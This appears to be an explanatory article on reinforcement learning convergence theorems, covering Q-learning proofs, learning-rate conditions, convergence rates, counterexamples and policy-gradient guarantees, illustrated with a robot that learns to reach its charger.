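# Convergence guarantees for reinforcement learning and why they do not cover agents acting in the real world

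## What a convergence guarantee promises

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, list games, robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare among its uses, along with the later stages of training large language models. Mathematicians have proved convergence guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms. These are theorems showing that if the task and the learning procedure meet certain conditions, the agent's estimates or its behaviour approach some target as learning goes on. Both the targets and the conditions differ a good deal from theorem to theorem.

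### A robot that must reach its charger

Riddle (1999) introduced students to the subject with a robot that learns to dock with its battery charger. The robot receives a reward of 100 for connecting and 0 for everything else. In a smaller version of that task, a corridor has three cells, A, B and C from left to right, with the charger just beyond C. The robot moves left or right at each step. Moving right from C connects it to the charger and earns 100, while moving left from A only bumps it against a wall.

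This description is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (the cells), actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step. One action in one state is a state-action pair, and the corridor has six of them. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, as Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. The robot's cell is enough if the robot always moves equally well. If a weak battery slows the wheels, the state must include the charge level too. The agent must also be able to see the state. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts the MDP with a more general model, the partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives only an observation,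 such as a camera image, and not the state itself.

An episode is one complete run of the task. Here it ends when the robot docks, and somebody then carries the robot back to A to start the next one. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "always move right".

Comparing policies requires weighing early rewards against late ones. Otherwise, a robot that wanders for an hour before docking earns the same 100 as one that drives straight there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, driving straight from A is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81.

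The Q-value of a state-action pair is the expected discounted reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Moving right has a Q-value of 100 in C, 90 in B and 81 in A. Moving left in C has a Q-value of 81, because it puts the robot in B, where the best it can get is 90, one step later. Moving left in B or A is worth 72.9. These numbers satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q∗(s′, a′)

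Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. For moving right in B, the equation gives 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90. A finite MDP has exactly one table of Q-values that solves the equation for every state-action pair. An agent with this table can act optimally without planning by taking the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

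The robot, however, starts without the table and without the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate from experience. Suppose that the floor is slippery and that the wheels spin on one attempt in five, leaving the robot where it was. The true value of moving right in C then drops to about 97.6. A single attempt never shows that number. It suggests 100 if the robot docks, and about 87.8 if it slips and has to try again. So the robot moves its estimate only part of the way towards each new figure:

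new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (new figure − old estimate)

When the learning rate is 0.1 and the estimate is already correct, a success raises the estimate by 0.24 and a slip lowers it by 0.98. These changes cancel on average, but the estimate never stops fluctuating. It can settle if the learning rate shrinks over time.

The robot must also explore, which means trying actions that look bad. In *Multi-armed Bandits*, another chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto simulated 2,000 random problems, each with a single state and ten actions. A greedy learner, which always took the action with the highest estimate, found the best action in only about a third of them. In the rest, its first tries of the best action gave disappointing rewards, and it never tried that action again. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small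 probability ε and otherwise acts greedily.

### Where learning ends, and when

The best-known theorem in the field concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after each step. Under the theorem's conditions, the whole table approaches the true Q-values as the number of steps goes to infinity, but the theorem does not bound the error at any particular step. The limit of a sequence does not depend on its first billion terms, so a robot could have absurd estimates for its first billion moves without contradicting the theorem. Sutton and Barto give a similar warning about ε-greedy exploration, whose asymptotic guarantees "say little about the practical effectiveness of the methods".

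Correct estimates do not guarantee optimal behaviour. In the ten-action problems, a learner with ε fixed at 0.1 could choose the best action at most 91% of the time, because a tenth of its choices were random and nine in ten of those were wrong. With the same ε, the corridor robot would turn the wrong way on 5% of its moves even with a perfect table. Behaviour can become optimal only if exploration fades away or somebody switches it off.

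Other theorems, about policy-gradient methods, guarantee convergence to a stationary point, which can be a much weaker result. These methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. That direction is the gradient, and a stationary point is a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero. Suppose the robot's parameters are its probabilities of moving right in each of the three cells, and every episode begins in A. If all three are zero, the robot pushes against the wall forever and earns nothing. Raising any one probability alone changes nothing, because the robot has to move right in all three cells to get from A to the charger. The gradient is therefore zero, and the worst possible policy is a stationary point. With all three probabilities at 1%, the chance of driving straight to the charger is one in a million even on a dry floor, so the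 gradient is still almost zero.

What both kinds of theorem lack is a date. A finite-sample bound supplies one, or at least a rate. Chen and colleagues define the quantity of interest as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. One of their theorems covers temporal-difference learning, a method that estimates how much reward a fixed policy earns from each state and does not search for a better policy. With S states, and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the number of samples that suffices to bring every estimate within ε of the truth (ε here is an error, and has nothing to do with exploration) grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

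S / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples required. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99, so that the agent takes account of rewards about ten times further off, multiplies that number by a thousand. The theorem describes one constant only as "sufficiently large", so it can't be used to calculate a number of hours. It also assumes a simulator that can produce a sample from any state on demand, whereas a robot in a corridor has to drive to C to learn anything about C.

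Such bounds cover the worst case, and a particular task can be far easier. If the robot knows all the transition probabilities, it can compute its table by value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every entry. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If that error starts at 100 and γ = 0.9, it is guaranteed to be below 1 after 44 sweeps. On the dry corridor, a table that starts with all zeros is exactly right after four sweeps.

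### What "almost surely" adds

Learning from experience is random, so a convergence theorem has to specify which runs it covers. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, state the result for "almost all" trajectories. Runs in which the estimates fail to converge may exist, but together they have probability zero, like a fair coin landing heads forever.

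Almost sure convergence means that in a single run, with probability one, the errors eventually become small and stay small. For someone who owns one robot, this matters more than a guarantee about the average over many runs. Suppose that a robot's table is badly wrong at step n with probability 1/n, independently at each step. The chance of finding it wrong at step n shrinks towards zero as n grows, but because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, almost every run contains infinitely many such failures. Almost sure convergence rules this out. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, whose 1951 theorem underlies the proof, at first established only the weaker result that the squared error goes to zero on average over runs.

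Convergence with probability one is a result about the MDP, though. If the MDP misdescribes the corridor, for instance because the floor gets more slippery every week, the result does not show that the robot's learning will converge.

### When a condition fails

*Q-Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), describes the conditions of the Q-learning theorem as sufficient, meaning that the estimates converge whenever the conditions hold. The conditions concern how the learning rates shrink and how often the agent tries each state-action pair. If one of them fails, the theorem no longer applies, and the estimates may or may not converge.

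Breaking the conditions sometimes does little harm. Van Roy trained a simulated car to cross a slippery grid using Q-learning with a fixed learning rate of 0.1, which breaks one of the conditions. The car's peak performance was similar to that of a method that knew the slip probabilities, but it improved about ten times more slowly and its results fluctuated more. Sutton and Barto report that practitioners seldom use learning rates that satisfy the conditions, partly because such rates often make learning very slow. One theoretical guarantee, the temporal-difference bound of Chen and colleagues, also permits a constant learning rate, provided that it is set in advance to suit the planned number of steps.

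In other cases the agent fails completely. Van Roy describes an agent with one state and two actions, which pay 1 and 0. Its initial estimates are −1 for the better action and 0, which is correct, for the worse. If it always acts greedily, it takes the worse action, receives the 0 it predicted, and so never tries the better one.

An agent must visit every state-action pair endlessly to get every estimate right, but it can learn to act well with far fewer visits. If the corridor robot stops trying to move left in C after a few attempts, its estimate for that pair freezes, and the table will never be entirely correct unless the estimate freezes at 81. The robot still behaves optimally in C as long as the frozen estimate is below its estimate of 100 for moving right. Van Roy proves a similar but general result for agents that know the transition probabilities. Given suitably high initial estimates,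 such an agent eventually takes only optimal actions, even if it stops visiting some pairs.

If an agent violates a condition of a convergence theorem, the theorem gives no reason to expect optimal behaviour from it. This does not mean the agent will behave badly, but any claim that it will behave optimally needs support from another theorem or from experiments.

Embodied agents, such as robots, learn while acting in the physical world, where they can be damaged and their hardware and software can change. The formalism separates the agent from its environment. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. By that rule, a robot's motors and the computation of its reward belong to the environment, even though the reward is presumably computed inside the robot. In a physical robot, the motors, the reward computation and the stored learning rate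 are all in one machine. Its battery wears out after a finite number of trips. If a staircase replaced the wall, one wrong move from A may end the learning permanently. If the robot's software can write to its own memory, it may be able to overwrite the learning rate.

Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), is a prominent source of the objection that real agents do not meet the conditions of convergence theorems.

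## How Q-learning is proved to converge

Assessing that objection takes the exact conditions. Q-learning is a good place to start, because each of its conditions has an identifiable job in the proof. Christopher Watkins introduced the algorithm in his doctoral thesis of 1989. After every step the agent knows the state s it was in, the action a it took, the reward r it received and the next state s′. It then changes one entry of its table:

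Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The quantity in square brackets is the target, the "new figure" that the estimate moves towards. If the step ends the episode, the target is r.

Suppose the floor is dry and the corridor robot starts with a table of zeros, uses a learning rate of 0.5, and drives straight to the charger every time. In the first episode, only the entry for moving right in C changes, rising to 50. In the second, that entry rises to 75, and the entry for moving right in B rises to 22.5, which is half of 0.9 × 50. The entry for moving right in A stays at zero until the third episode, because the reward's influence spreads back one cell per episode.

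The maximum in the target lets the agent learn about a policy it is not following. A robot that turns left and right at random still computes each target as if it would take the action with the highest estimated value from the next state onwards. Its table can therefore approach the optimal Q-values even though the robot keeps moving at random.

### The theorem and its first proof

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in a technical note titled *Q-Learning*, proved the convergence theorem for a finite MDP with bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1, and a table with one entry per state-action pair. Let αᵢ(s, a) be the learning rate the agent uses on the i-th occasion that it tries action a in state s. Every rate must be at least 0 and less than 1, and for every pair the rates must satisfy

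Σ αᵢ(s, a) = ∞ and Σ αᵢ(s, a)² < ∞

Then every entry of the table converges to its true value Q∗(s, a) with probability one. The two requirements on the sums are the Robbins-Monro conditions. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both, since they add up to infinity while their squares add up to about 0.64.

The proof uses an imaginary card game. The agent writes each step of its experience on a card, along with the learning rate it used, and stacks the cards with the newest on top. The bottom card holds the initial estimates. A player who wants to take action a in state s goes down through the deck to the first card that records a in s, then tosses a coin whose chance of heads is the learning rate on that card. On heads, the player collects the reward written there, moves to the next state written there, and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and looks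 further down for another match. If the player reaches the bottom card, they collect the initial estimate and the game ends.

Watkins and Dayan showed that the agent's current estimate of Q(s, a) equals the discounted winnings an optimal player of the card game would expect from starting in state s with action a. They then showed that as the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real MDP, so the estimates must approach the real Q-values.

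The thesis had only sketched a proof. In *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls that Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, contacted him to point out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability one. The 1992 note supplied that proof.

### Shrinking errors and averaging noise

The card-game proof applies only to Q-learning. Soon afterwards, *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) and *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) gave an argument that also covers other algorithms. Both treat Q-learning as a case of stochastic approximation, the theory, begun by Robbins and Monro, of solving equations from noisy measurements.

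The argument splits the target into its expected value and a remainder. The expected value, written F(Q)(s, a), is the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, computed from the agent's current table Q instead of the true one. F is the Bellman operator, which turns one table into another and leaves only Q∗ unchanged. The remainder, w, is noise. An update then has the form

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [F(Q)(s, a) + w]

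Given everything that has happened so far, w has mean zero because the environment draws the next state with the correct probabilities. This is why the effects of the robot's successes and slips cancel on average once its table is correct.

The Bellman operator shrinks errors. Suppose no entry in the table is wrong by more than 10. The highest entry for each next state is then also within 10 of the true maximum, and an average over next states is no worse. Multiplying by γ = 0.9 brings the bound down to 9. In symbols,

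max |F(Q) − Q∗| ≤ γ max |Q − Q∗|

where both maxima run over all state-action pairs. Mathematicians call such an operator a contraction. Value iteration applies it cleanly to the whole table at once, whereas Q-learning applies it to one entry at a time, only part of the way, and with noise added.

Tsitsiklis tracked the noise separately, as a quantity W that follows the same update rule as the estimate: W ← (1 − α)W + αw. W is a running average of the zero-mean errors w, and a result older than Q-learning shows that it goes to zero with probability one under the Robbins-Monro conditions.

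The proof then combines the two facts in stages. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and every error is below 100 and will stay there. Once the averaged noise stays below 0.9 permanently, each update moves its entry towards the range within 90 of the true value, apart from the noise, so eventually all errors stay below 91.8. The same argument then applies with 91.8 in place of 100, once the noise has fallen a little further. After 54 such stages, every error is below 1. Each stage takes a finite number of steps, but the proof does not bound that number, so the theorem does not limit how long convergence takes.

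The argument starts from a bound on the errors. If rewards lie between 0 and 100 and γ = 0.9, estimates that begin between 0 and 1,000 stay there, because no target can exceed 100 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1,000. Tsitsiklis also proved that the estimates stay bounded when rewards have no upper limit but have finite variance.

Existing Robbins-Monro theory did not provide everything the proofs needed, because its standard methods measure progress by something like the sum of squared errors, which the Bellman operator can increase. For example, a hundred state-action pairs might all lead to one state, and the table's only error might be an error of 10 in that state's highest entry. Applying the operator once with γ = 0.9 can then give each of the hundred pairs an error of 9. The largest error falls from 10 to 9, but the sum of squares rises from 100 to at least 8,100. Both proofs therefore had to extend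 the theory to measure progress by the largest error.

Tsitsiklis also loosened a restriction in the 1992 proof, which he read as implicitly treating the learning rates as fixed in advance. On that reading, it excluded agents that use their experience to decide what to explore. His version allows the choice of pair and the learning rate to depend on the whole history, as long as the agent fixes both before it sees the new sample. Otherwise the noise no longer averages to zero. For example, if the corridor robot always used half the learning rate for slips that it used for successes, its estimate for moving right in C would settle near 98.8 instead of the true value of 97.6, even if both rates shrank over time.

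Discounting is not always necessary either. Watkins and Dayan sketched an extension to γ = 1 for tasks in which every policy eventually reaches a goal state. The corridor is not such a task, since a robot that always moves left never docks. Tsitsiklis covered tasks where some policies never reach a goal state, provided those policies have infinite expected cost (as they would if every move had a positive cost) and the estimates stay bounded.

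### What each sum does

The rates have to add up to infinity so that the agent can forget its initial estimates. Consider rates of 1/n², starting from n = 2. Their squares have a finite sum, but so do the rates themselves, which add up to about 0.64. If there is no noise and the target stays put, each update multiplies the error by 1 − 1/n². The product of these factors up to n = N is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/N²) = (N + 1) / 2N

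which tends to 1/2. Half of the initial error stays for ever. In the card game, 1/2 is the chance that every coin lands tails and the player drops through to the bottom card, however tall the deck.

On the dry corridor, if a robot used these rates and started with a table of zeros, its estimate for moving right in C would approach 50, where the true value is 100. The errors are larger further back, because the targets for B depend on the estimate for C. The estimate for moving right in B could never exceed 22.5, against a true value of 90, and the estimate for moving right in A would stay below 10.2, against 81. Rates that drop to zero permanently, for any reason, also leave a permanent error.

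The sum of squares controls the noise. With a constant rate α, each update multiplies the existing variance of the error by (1 − α)² and adds α²σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise in a single target. The variance v settles where the loss and the gain balance:

v = (1 − α)² v + α²σ², so v = ασ² / (2 − α)

For α = 0.1 that is about 5% of the noise variance. In the slippery corridor, the estimate for moving right in C would keep fluctuating around 97.6 with a standard deviation of a little over 1. More experience does not reduce the fluctuation, because the latest card always has a one-in-ten chance of being the one used.

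In a larger problem, a constant learning rate can cause bias as well as jitter. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* (2026) compares learning rates on a four-by-four grid with γ = 0.99, over 20,000 episodes. Q-learning with a constant rate did not converge, and larger constants produced more bias. The maximum in the target is a likely cause. When several actions have noisy estimates, the highest estimate is more often too high than too low, and the update passes that overestimate on to earlier states. Rates that decreased linearly to zero over the planned run did about as well as constant rates early on and also converged, but this schedule requires choosing the length of the run in advance.

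The condition on the squares is not strictly necessary. Rates of 1/√n break it, because their squares are 1/n, which add up to infinity. But the leftover variance is roughly proportional to the current rate, so it still goes to zero. Convergence proofs for such rates exist, but they use other methods.

Requiring the squared learning rates to have a finite sum rules out rates that shrink to zero too slowly for the estimates to converge. Suppose an agent estimates the probability that a fair coin lands heads, with a rate of 1/log₂ n at toss n. The average squared error goes to zero. But a run of log₂ n heads starts at toss n with probability 1/n, and these probabilities shrink so slowly that such runs keep occurring for ever. Each run moves the estimate about 63% of the way towards 1, so the estimate has zero probability of converging.

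### Infinitely many visits

The theorem's condition on the learning rates already requires the agent to try every state-action pair infinitely often, so the theorem has no separate condition on exploration. The rates for each pair must sum to infinity. A rate is added to that sum only when the agent tries the pair, and no rate exceeds 1, so a finite number of tries would give a finite sum.

Opinions differ on how strong the condition of infinite visitation is. Watkins and Dayan conceded that one might consider it strong, but argued that under the theorem's conditions no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. The corridor robot illustrates why. If it tries to dock only ten times, there is a chance of about one in ten million that it slips every time and learns nothing about the charger. A guarantee with probability one rules out even that chance, whereas somebody content with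 99.9999% could let the robot stop there. Szepesvári (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, called infinite visitation "a rather mild condition", which it is for a simulation that somebody can restart at will.

Although a pair's rates can only have an infinite sum if the agent tries the pair infinitely often, that is not always sufficient. It is sufficient if the agent keeps a separate count for each pair and uses a rate of 1/n on the n-th visit. But most programs use one shared schedule, with a rate of, say, 1/t at step t, whichever pair comes up. Suppose an agent with this schedule tries some pair only at steps 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on. It tries the pair infinitely often, but the rates it applies there are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the same sequence that leaves half the initial error in place.

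A shared schedule therefore needs an assurance that no pair becomes too rare. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, supplied one in a proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every inference. This was the first machine-checked proof that Q-learning converges almost surely when the samples come from one continuous stream of experience. Zhang had reason to want a machine check, since the mistakes he lists in published work include a major result in a peer-reviewed paper on a different algorithm, which the paper's erratum shows to be wrong, and a serious gap in a well-known textbook. About 1,000 lines of the Lean code, a tenth of the total, prove a single formula for a conditional expectation that a human reader would accept immediately.

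The Lean theorem assumes that the agent follows one fixed policy. Under that policy, every state-action pair must be reachable from every other, and the visits must not be locked into a regular cycle. The learning rate at step t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1. The lower limit of 2/3 is an artifact of Zhang's method; for samples drawn independently, he verified convergence for any rates that meet the Robbins-Monro conditions. The fixed policy is a more serious restriction because it excludes an agent that explores less as it learns, which is how most people would want a robot to behave.

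### Good estimates and good behaviour

The theorem is about the values in the table, and a robot that keeps moving at random never uses them to choose its actions. But *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that convergence of the estimates makes the corresponding greedy policy optimal in the limit. In a finite MDP, the greedy policy becomes optimal at a definite point, before the estimates have fully converged. In the dry corridor, the two actions are closest in value in A, where moving right is worth 81 and moving left 72.9. Once every error is below half that gap, or 4.05, the greedy policy is optimal.

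For its own behaviour to become optimal, the agent has to explore less and less without ever stopping. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, named this combination "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". It requires that the agent try each action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and that its choices become greedy in the limit. One way to meet both conditions is to act at random with probability c/n on the n-th visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1, and greedily otherwise. The exploration probabilities go to zero but have an infinite sum, so exploration never ends. With c/n² the sum would be finite, and the agent would eventually stop exploring.

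The random choices never stop, but they become very rare. With c = 0.5, the expected number in the first million visits to a state is about seven. An action that looks bad early on might get only three or four more tries over those visits.

Singh and colleagues also assumed a communicating environment, where every state can be reached from every other under some policy. Otherwise the agent might be unable to revisit a state when it needs to. They noted that purely greedy learning, despite the risk of getting stuck on a bad action, had produced the best backgammon program of its day and good systems for scheduling and elevator control.

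While exploration continues, the optimal Q-values may not be the right guide to which action is best. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example with γ = 0.9 in which the better of two actions in one state is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. The better action leads towards a state where one wrong move loses a lot of reward. If the agent explores half of the time, it makes that move often enough to reverse the order, with the safer action worth 58.8 and the other 58.6. Q-learning still converges to the first pair of values, which assume that the agent never explores. A related algorithm, SARSA, replaces the maximum in the target with the estimate for the action the agent takes next, so its values account for the reward lost through exploration. However, SARSA reaches the optimal Q-values only if exploration fades.

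### How slow convergence can be

Szepesvári put a rate on the theorem. He assumed that each pair keeps its own count n and uses the rate 1/n, and that the agent draws state-action pairs independently from a fixed distribution. Let R be the probability of the least frequent pair divided by that of the most frequent, so that R = 1 when visits are perfectly even. For discount factors above 1/2, he proved that with probability one the error after t steps is eventually at most a constant times

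1 / t^(R(1 − γ))

as long as R(1 − γ) is below 1/2. (Above that, the bound falls roughly like 1/√t, and the discount factor drops out of the exponent.)

With γ = 0.9 and even visits, the exponent is 0.1, and halving the bound takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as many steps. With γ = 0.99, the exponent is 0.01, and halving the bound takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many, a 31-digit number. Uneven visits also lower the exponent. If γ = 0.9 and one pair is visited a tenth as often as another, the exponent is again 0.01. If exploration fades away, R goes to zero and the result no longer applies. Szepesvári expected similar rates to still hold but left the proof to other work.

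*Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020) shows that convergence can really be this slow, by proving a lower bound on the error. With learning rates of 1/n, a discount factor γ above 1/2, and some further conditions, the mean squared error falls no faster than 1/n^(2(1 − γ)). Taking the square root gives an exponent of 1 − γ, the same as Szepesvári's for even visits.

With a learning rate of 1/n, Q-learning can converge very slowly even without noise, because the rate shrinks before the agent has corrected its initial error. In a simple example, there is one state with one action, which gives zero reward and leads back to the same state. The true Q-value is 0, and the agent starts with an estimate of 1. The target is γ times the current estimate, so with γ = 0.99 it is only 1% lower than that estimate. The nth update therefore removes a fraction 0.01/n of the error. After a million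 updates, about 87% of the initial error remains.

The remedy is to shrink the learning rate more slowly. Rates of 1/t^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1, also satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions. *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) shows that with these rates the time to converge grows only polynomially in 1/(1 − γ), whereas with rates of 1/t it grows exponentially, and gives an example where that exponential growth is unavoidable. In the one-state problem, changing the rate from 1/n to 1/n^0.6 leaves about 0.2% of the initial error after a million updates, instead of 87%.

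Another option keeps the 1/n form but multiplies n by 1 − γ. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) analyses learning rates of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n), and the number of steps needed is again polynomial in 1/(1 − γ). In the one-state problem the factors cancel, leaving an error of 1/(1 + 0.01n) after n updates, or about 0.01% after a million. *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* recommends nearly the same rate, 1/n divided by 1 − γ.

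All of these schedules meet the conditions of the same theorem, which guarantees the same limit for each. In practice, the choice of schedule can matter more than the guarantee because it affects how long convergence takes. Even with a well-chosen schedule, an agent in a large environment needs a long time to visit every state-action pair often enough.

### When uneven visits change the answer

In discounted Q-learning, uneven visits affect the speed of convergence but not the limit. Whichever entry the agent updates, the expected target's error is at most γ times the largest error in the table, so frequent updates to some entries cannot permanently pull the others to wrong values. Closely related algorithms lack this property, and their final values depend on the balance between visits and learning rates.

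One such algorithm is Q-learning for average reward. It applies to tasks that never end, such as routing traffic through a network, where the aim is to maximise the long-run reward per step without discounting. The Q-values then measure how much better or worse an action is than the long-run average. Only the differences between them matter, so adding 5 to every entry changes no decision. At a correct table, the Bellman operator (with γ = 1) raises every entry by r∗, the best achievable average reward, instead of leaving the entries unchanged.

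If the agent updates all entries at the same pace, they drift upwards together and the differences between them are preserved. If it visits one pair three times as often as another and uses one shared learning-rate schedule, the entry for the frequent pair drifts three times as fast, and the differences become wrong. Chen and Nanda (2025), in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, proved that with a shared schedule such as 1/k this algorithm in general does not converge to any of the correct tables. With a separate count for each pair, the rare pair gets a larger rate on each visit, which makes up for its fewer visits. Under a condition that makes the Bellman operator shrink differences between entries, the mean squared error in those differences then falls roughly as 1/k.

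*O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) is consistent with this diagnosis. It analyses another version of average-reward Q-learning that updates every pair at every step. No pair is updated less often than the others, and a single shared schedule is enough for convergence.

The other case is Monte Carlo control with exploring starts. Each episode begins with a state-action pair chosen at random from all possible pairs, each with some chance of selection. The agent then follows its greedy policy to the end of the episode and moves its estimate for the starting pair towards the total discounted reward it collected. The contraction argument does not apply to this method, although Richard Sutton wrote in 1999 that it was hard to imagine a method "simpler or more likely to converge". The argument fails because the targets reflect the value of the current greedy policy, which may be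 a bad one, and jump whenever that policy changes.

*Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) describes a task in which the method fails. The task has three states in a ring. In each state, "move" earns 1 and leads to the next state, while "stay" earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.9 and each step has a 10% chance of ending the episode, so always moving is worth about 5.3. Each state-action pair has a learning rate of 1/n on its nth update and a fixed minimum chance of being the starting pair. Both Robbins-Monro conditions therefore hold, and every pair is visited infinitely often. Even so, from one set of initial estimates, 99.6% of runs converged to a table in which "move" and "stay" both have a value of about 1.6 in every state.

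The cycle persists because the learning rate for each pair shrinks as the number of updates to that pair grows. The rule for choosing starting pairs leads the agent through a cycle of bad policies, during which it updates "move" more often than "stay", so the learning rates for "move" become smaller. When noise pushes the table into the region where always moving is the greedy policy, the agent tries both actions equally often, but the updates for "stay" are larger. The estimates for "stay" catch up, and the agent returns to the cycle.

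Oliviers and Vinnicombe fixed this version of the method by dividing a shared learning rate by the probability of choosing the action in its state. If the starting rule picks "stay" one time in ten and "move" nine times in ten, "stay" is updated one-ninth as often as "move", but its updates are nine times as large. They proved that with this change, and with ties between equally good actions broken at random, the Q-values converge to the optimal ones with probability one.

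A more common version of the method updates every pair that occurs in an episode. The evidence that this version can fail is strong but falls short of a proof. Oliviers and Vinnicombe analysed a 13-state ring without noise and found that the estimates spiral into a suboptimal point. They then simulated 40,000 noisy runs of a billion steps each. When "stay" began with a count of 3,000 in each state, about 19% of runs escaped, according to their fitted formula. With a count of 12,000, which makes the learning rates smaller from the outset, the formula gives about 0.01%. In both tasks the starting rule depends on the agent's current estimates, and its designers chose it to produce the failure. Earlier work had already proved that the version that updates only the starting pair converges with uniform starts and a shared learning rate.

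## What policy-gradient methods are proved to reach

Q-learning estimates values and derives its policy from them, while policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters θ directly. Policy-gradient methods can get stuck at a stationary point with the worst possible policy, as in the example of the corridor robot that always moves left. Since 2019, however, researchers have proved that some of these methods reach an optimal policy, under conditions very different from those for Q-learning. The most important condition concerns where training episodes start.

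### The gradient and where it vanishes

Let V(μ) be the expected discounted reward of the current policy when episodes begin in states drawn from the start distribution μ. The policy gradient theorem gives its gradient:

∇V(μ) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a)

The outer sum runs over states and the inner one over actions. The weight d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, with later steps discounted. Here Q(s, a) is the Q-value of the current policy, which is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in s and following that policy afterwards. The gradient ∇π(a | s) measures how the probability of the action changes with the parameters.

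Changing the policy changes which states the agent visits and the values of its actions, but the formula contains no derivative of d or Q. An agent can therefore estimate the gradient from its own experience without knowing the transition probabilities, which makes the theorem useful in practice.

The formula also explains why the corridor robot gets stuck. A robot that always moves left spends all its time in A, where moving right is worth nothing because the robot would turn back at B. In C, moving right is worth 100 and moving left is worth nothing, but the robot spends no time there, so every term of the sum is zero.

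The classical theory of gradient methods cannot exclude such outcomes. It assumes that the objective is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance the parameters move. With exact gradients and a learning rate η of at most 1/L, each update then raises the expected reward by at least η/2 times the squared length of the gradient. The total rise cannot exceed the initial shortfall from the best achievable value, Δ₀. After T updates, the smallest squared gradient so far is therefore at most

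2Δ₀ / (ηT)

This tends to zero, so the method finds points arbitrarily close to stationary. But the argument does not bound the gap in value between the current policy and the best one. A small gradient would imply a small gap if V were concave, with a single peak and no flat places elsewhere. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives an MDP in which V is not concave, whether the parameters are the action probabilities themselves or the softmax parameters described below.

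When the agent estimates its gradients from samples, the same reasoning usually requires learning rates that shrink according to the Robbins-Monro conditions, and it still shows convergence only to a stationary point. For many years, no one had proved anything stronger for REINFORCE, the classic algorithm of this kind.

### A global guarantee for softmax policies

Most of the newer theorems concern tabular softmax policies, which have one parameter θ(s, a) for each state-action pair. The probability of an action is

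π(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ exp θ(s, a′)

where the sum runs over all actions a′ in s. Raising one parameter makes that action more likely and the others less so, and no probability is ever exactly zero. For these policies the gradient becomes

∂V(μ)/∂θ(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) × d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a)

The last factor is the advantage, which is the Q-value of the action minus the current policy's average value in that state. Its sign determines whether the parameter goes up or down. The other two factors only scale the change, by how often the agent visits the state and how likely it is to take the action there. If both are 1%, the update is 10,000 times smaller than the advantage alone would make it. This is true of the exact gradient, so sampling error doesn't cause it.

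Finite parameters give every action a positive probability. If the agent also spends some time in every state, the gradient can be zero only when every advantage is zero, which means that no change of action would help. But as the parameters grow without limit, a policy can become nearly deterministic, and its gradient is then close to zero even if its most likely actions are bad. Approaching the optimal policy normally requires the parameters to grow without limit too, because that policy takes the best action every time.

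Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent ends up at the right infinity under four conditions:

- The policy is a tabular softmax in a finite MDP with rewards between 0 and 1.
- The method uses exact gradients.
- The start distribution μ gives every state a positive probability.
- The learning rate is constant and at most (1 − γ)³/8.

The value of every state then converges to its optimal value. For γ = 0.9 the largest permitted rate is 0.000125, and for γ = 0.99 it is a thousand times smaller.

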